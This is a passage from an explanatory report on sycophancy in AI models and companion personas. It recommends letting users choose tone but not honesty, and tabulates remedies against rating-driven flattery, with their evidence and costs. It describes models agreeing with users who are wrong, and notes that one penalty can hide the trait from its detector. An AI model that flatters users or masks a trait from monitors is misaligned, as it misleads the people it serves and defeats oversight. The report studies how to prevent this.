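On balance, it seems worth letting users choose a model's tone, length and warmth, but not its honesty. A companion should tell the teacher that he may be wrong about his son as readily as the plain assistant would, and the company should apply the same sycophancy test to both. It should also keep ratings of the companion out of the default model's training, and still check whether the companion's traits appear in the default. No one has tested these measures directly, and the people most attached to a companion may be the least willing to accept one that disagrees with them.

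| Remedy | Link it acts on | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large predicted bonuses | Training on ratings | Proof by Hardt | Weaker learning from all ratings |
| Reference data | Training on ratings | Image generator tested by Wei and colleagues | Expensive data, and protection only for listed traits |
| Restarting from the original model | Training on ratings | Preference experiments by Roe and colleagues | Loss of useful learning |
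| Removing model-written replies | Training on ratings | Calculation by Hardt | Less data, and subtle traits can get through |
| Agreement penalty | Training on ratings | Proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* | Needs a reliable detector of agreement |
| Rewards for standing firm | Training on ratings | Tests on five models by Mohsin and colleagues | Can make a model ignore good evidence |
| Ratings after the outcome | What users rate highly | 200-person study by Liang and colleagues | Slow or simulated, and needs a clear outcome |
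| Asking what people want | What users rate highly | Twitter study by Milli and colleagues | Misses bias that people can't see |
| Penalty on changes in taste | Effect on users | Simulations by Carroll and colleagues | Less engagement, and someone must define a bad change |
| Randomised and held-out groups | Effect on users (measurement only) | Method by Gao and colleagues, not yet applied to personas | Long trials, with some people on older models |
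| Penalty on an internal sycophancy direction | Training on ratings | Models of up to 32 billion parameters, by Fel and colleagues | Can hide the trait from its detector |
| Character training | Training on ratings | No public test against repeated user feedback | Side effects of the chosen traits |
| Tests that can block a launch | Release of the new model | The GPT-4o episode | Delays, and slow or targeted changes can pass |
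| Choice of personality | What users project | No direct test | Faster amplification within the companion setting |
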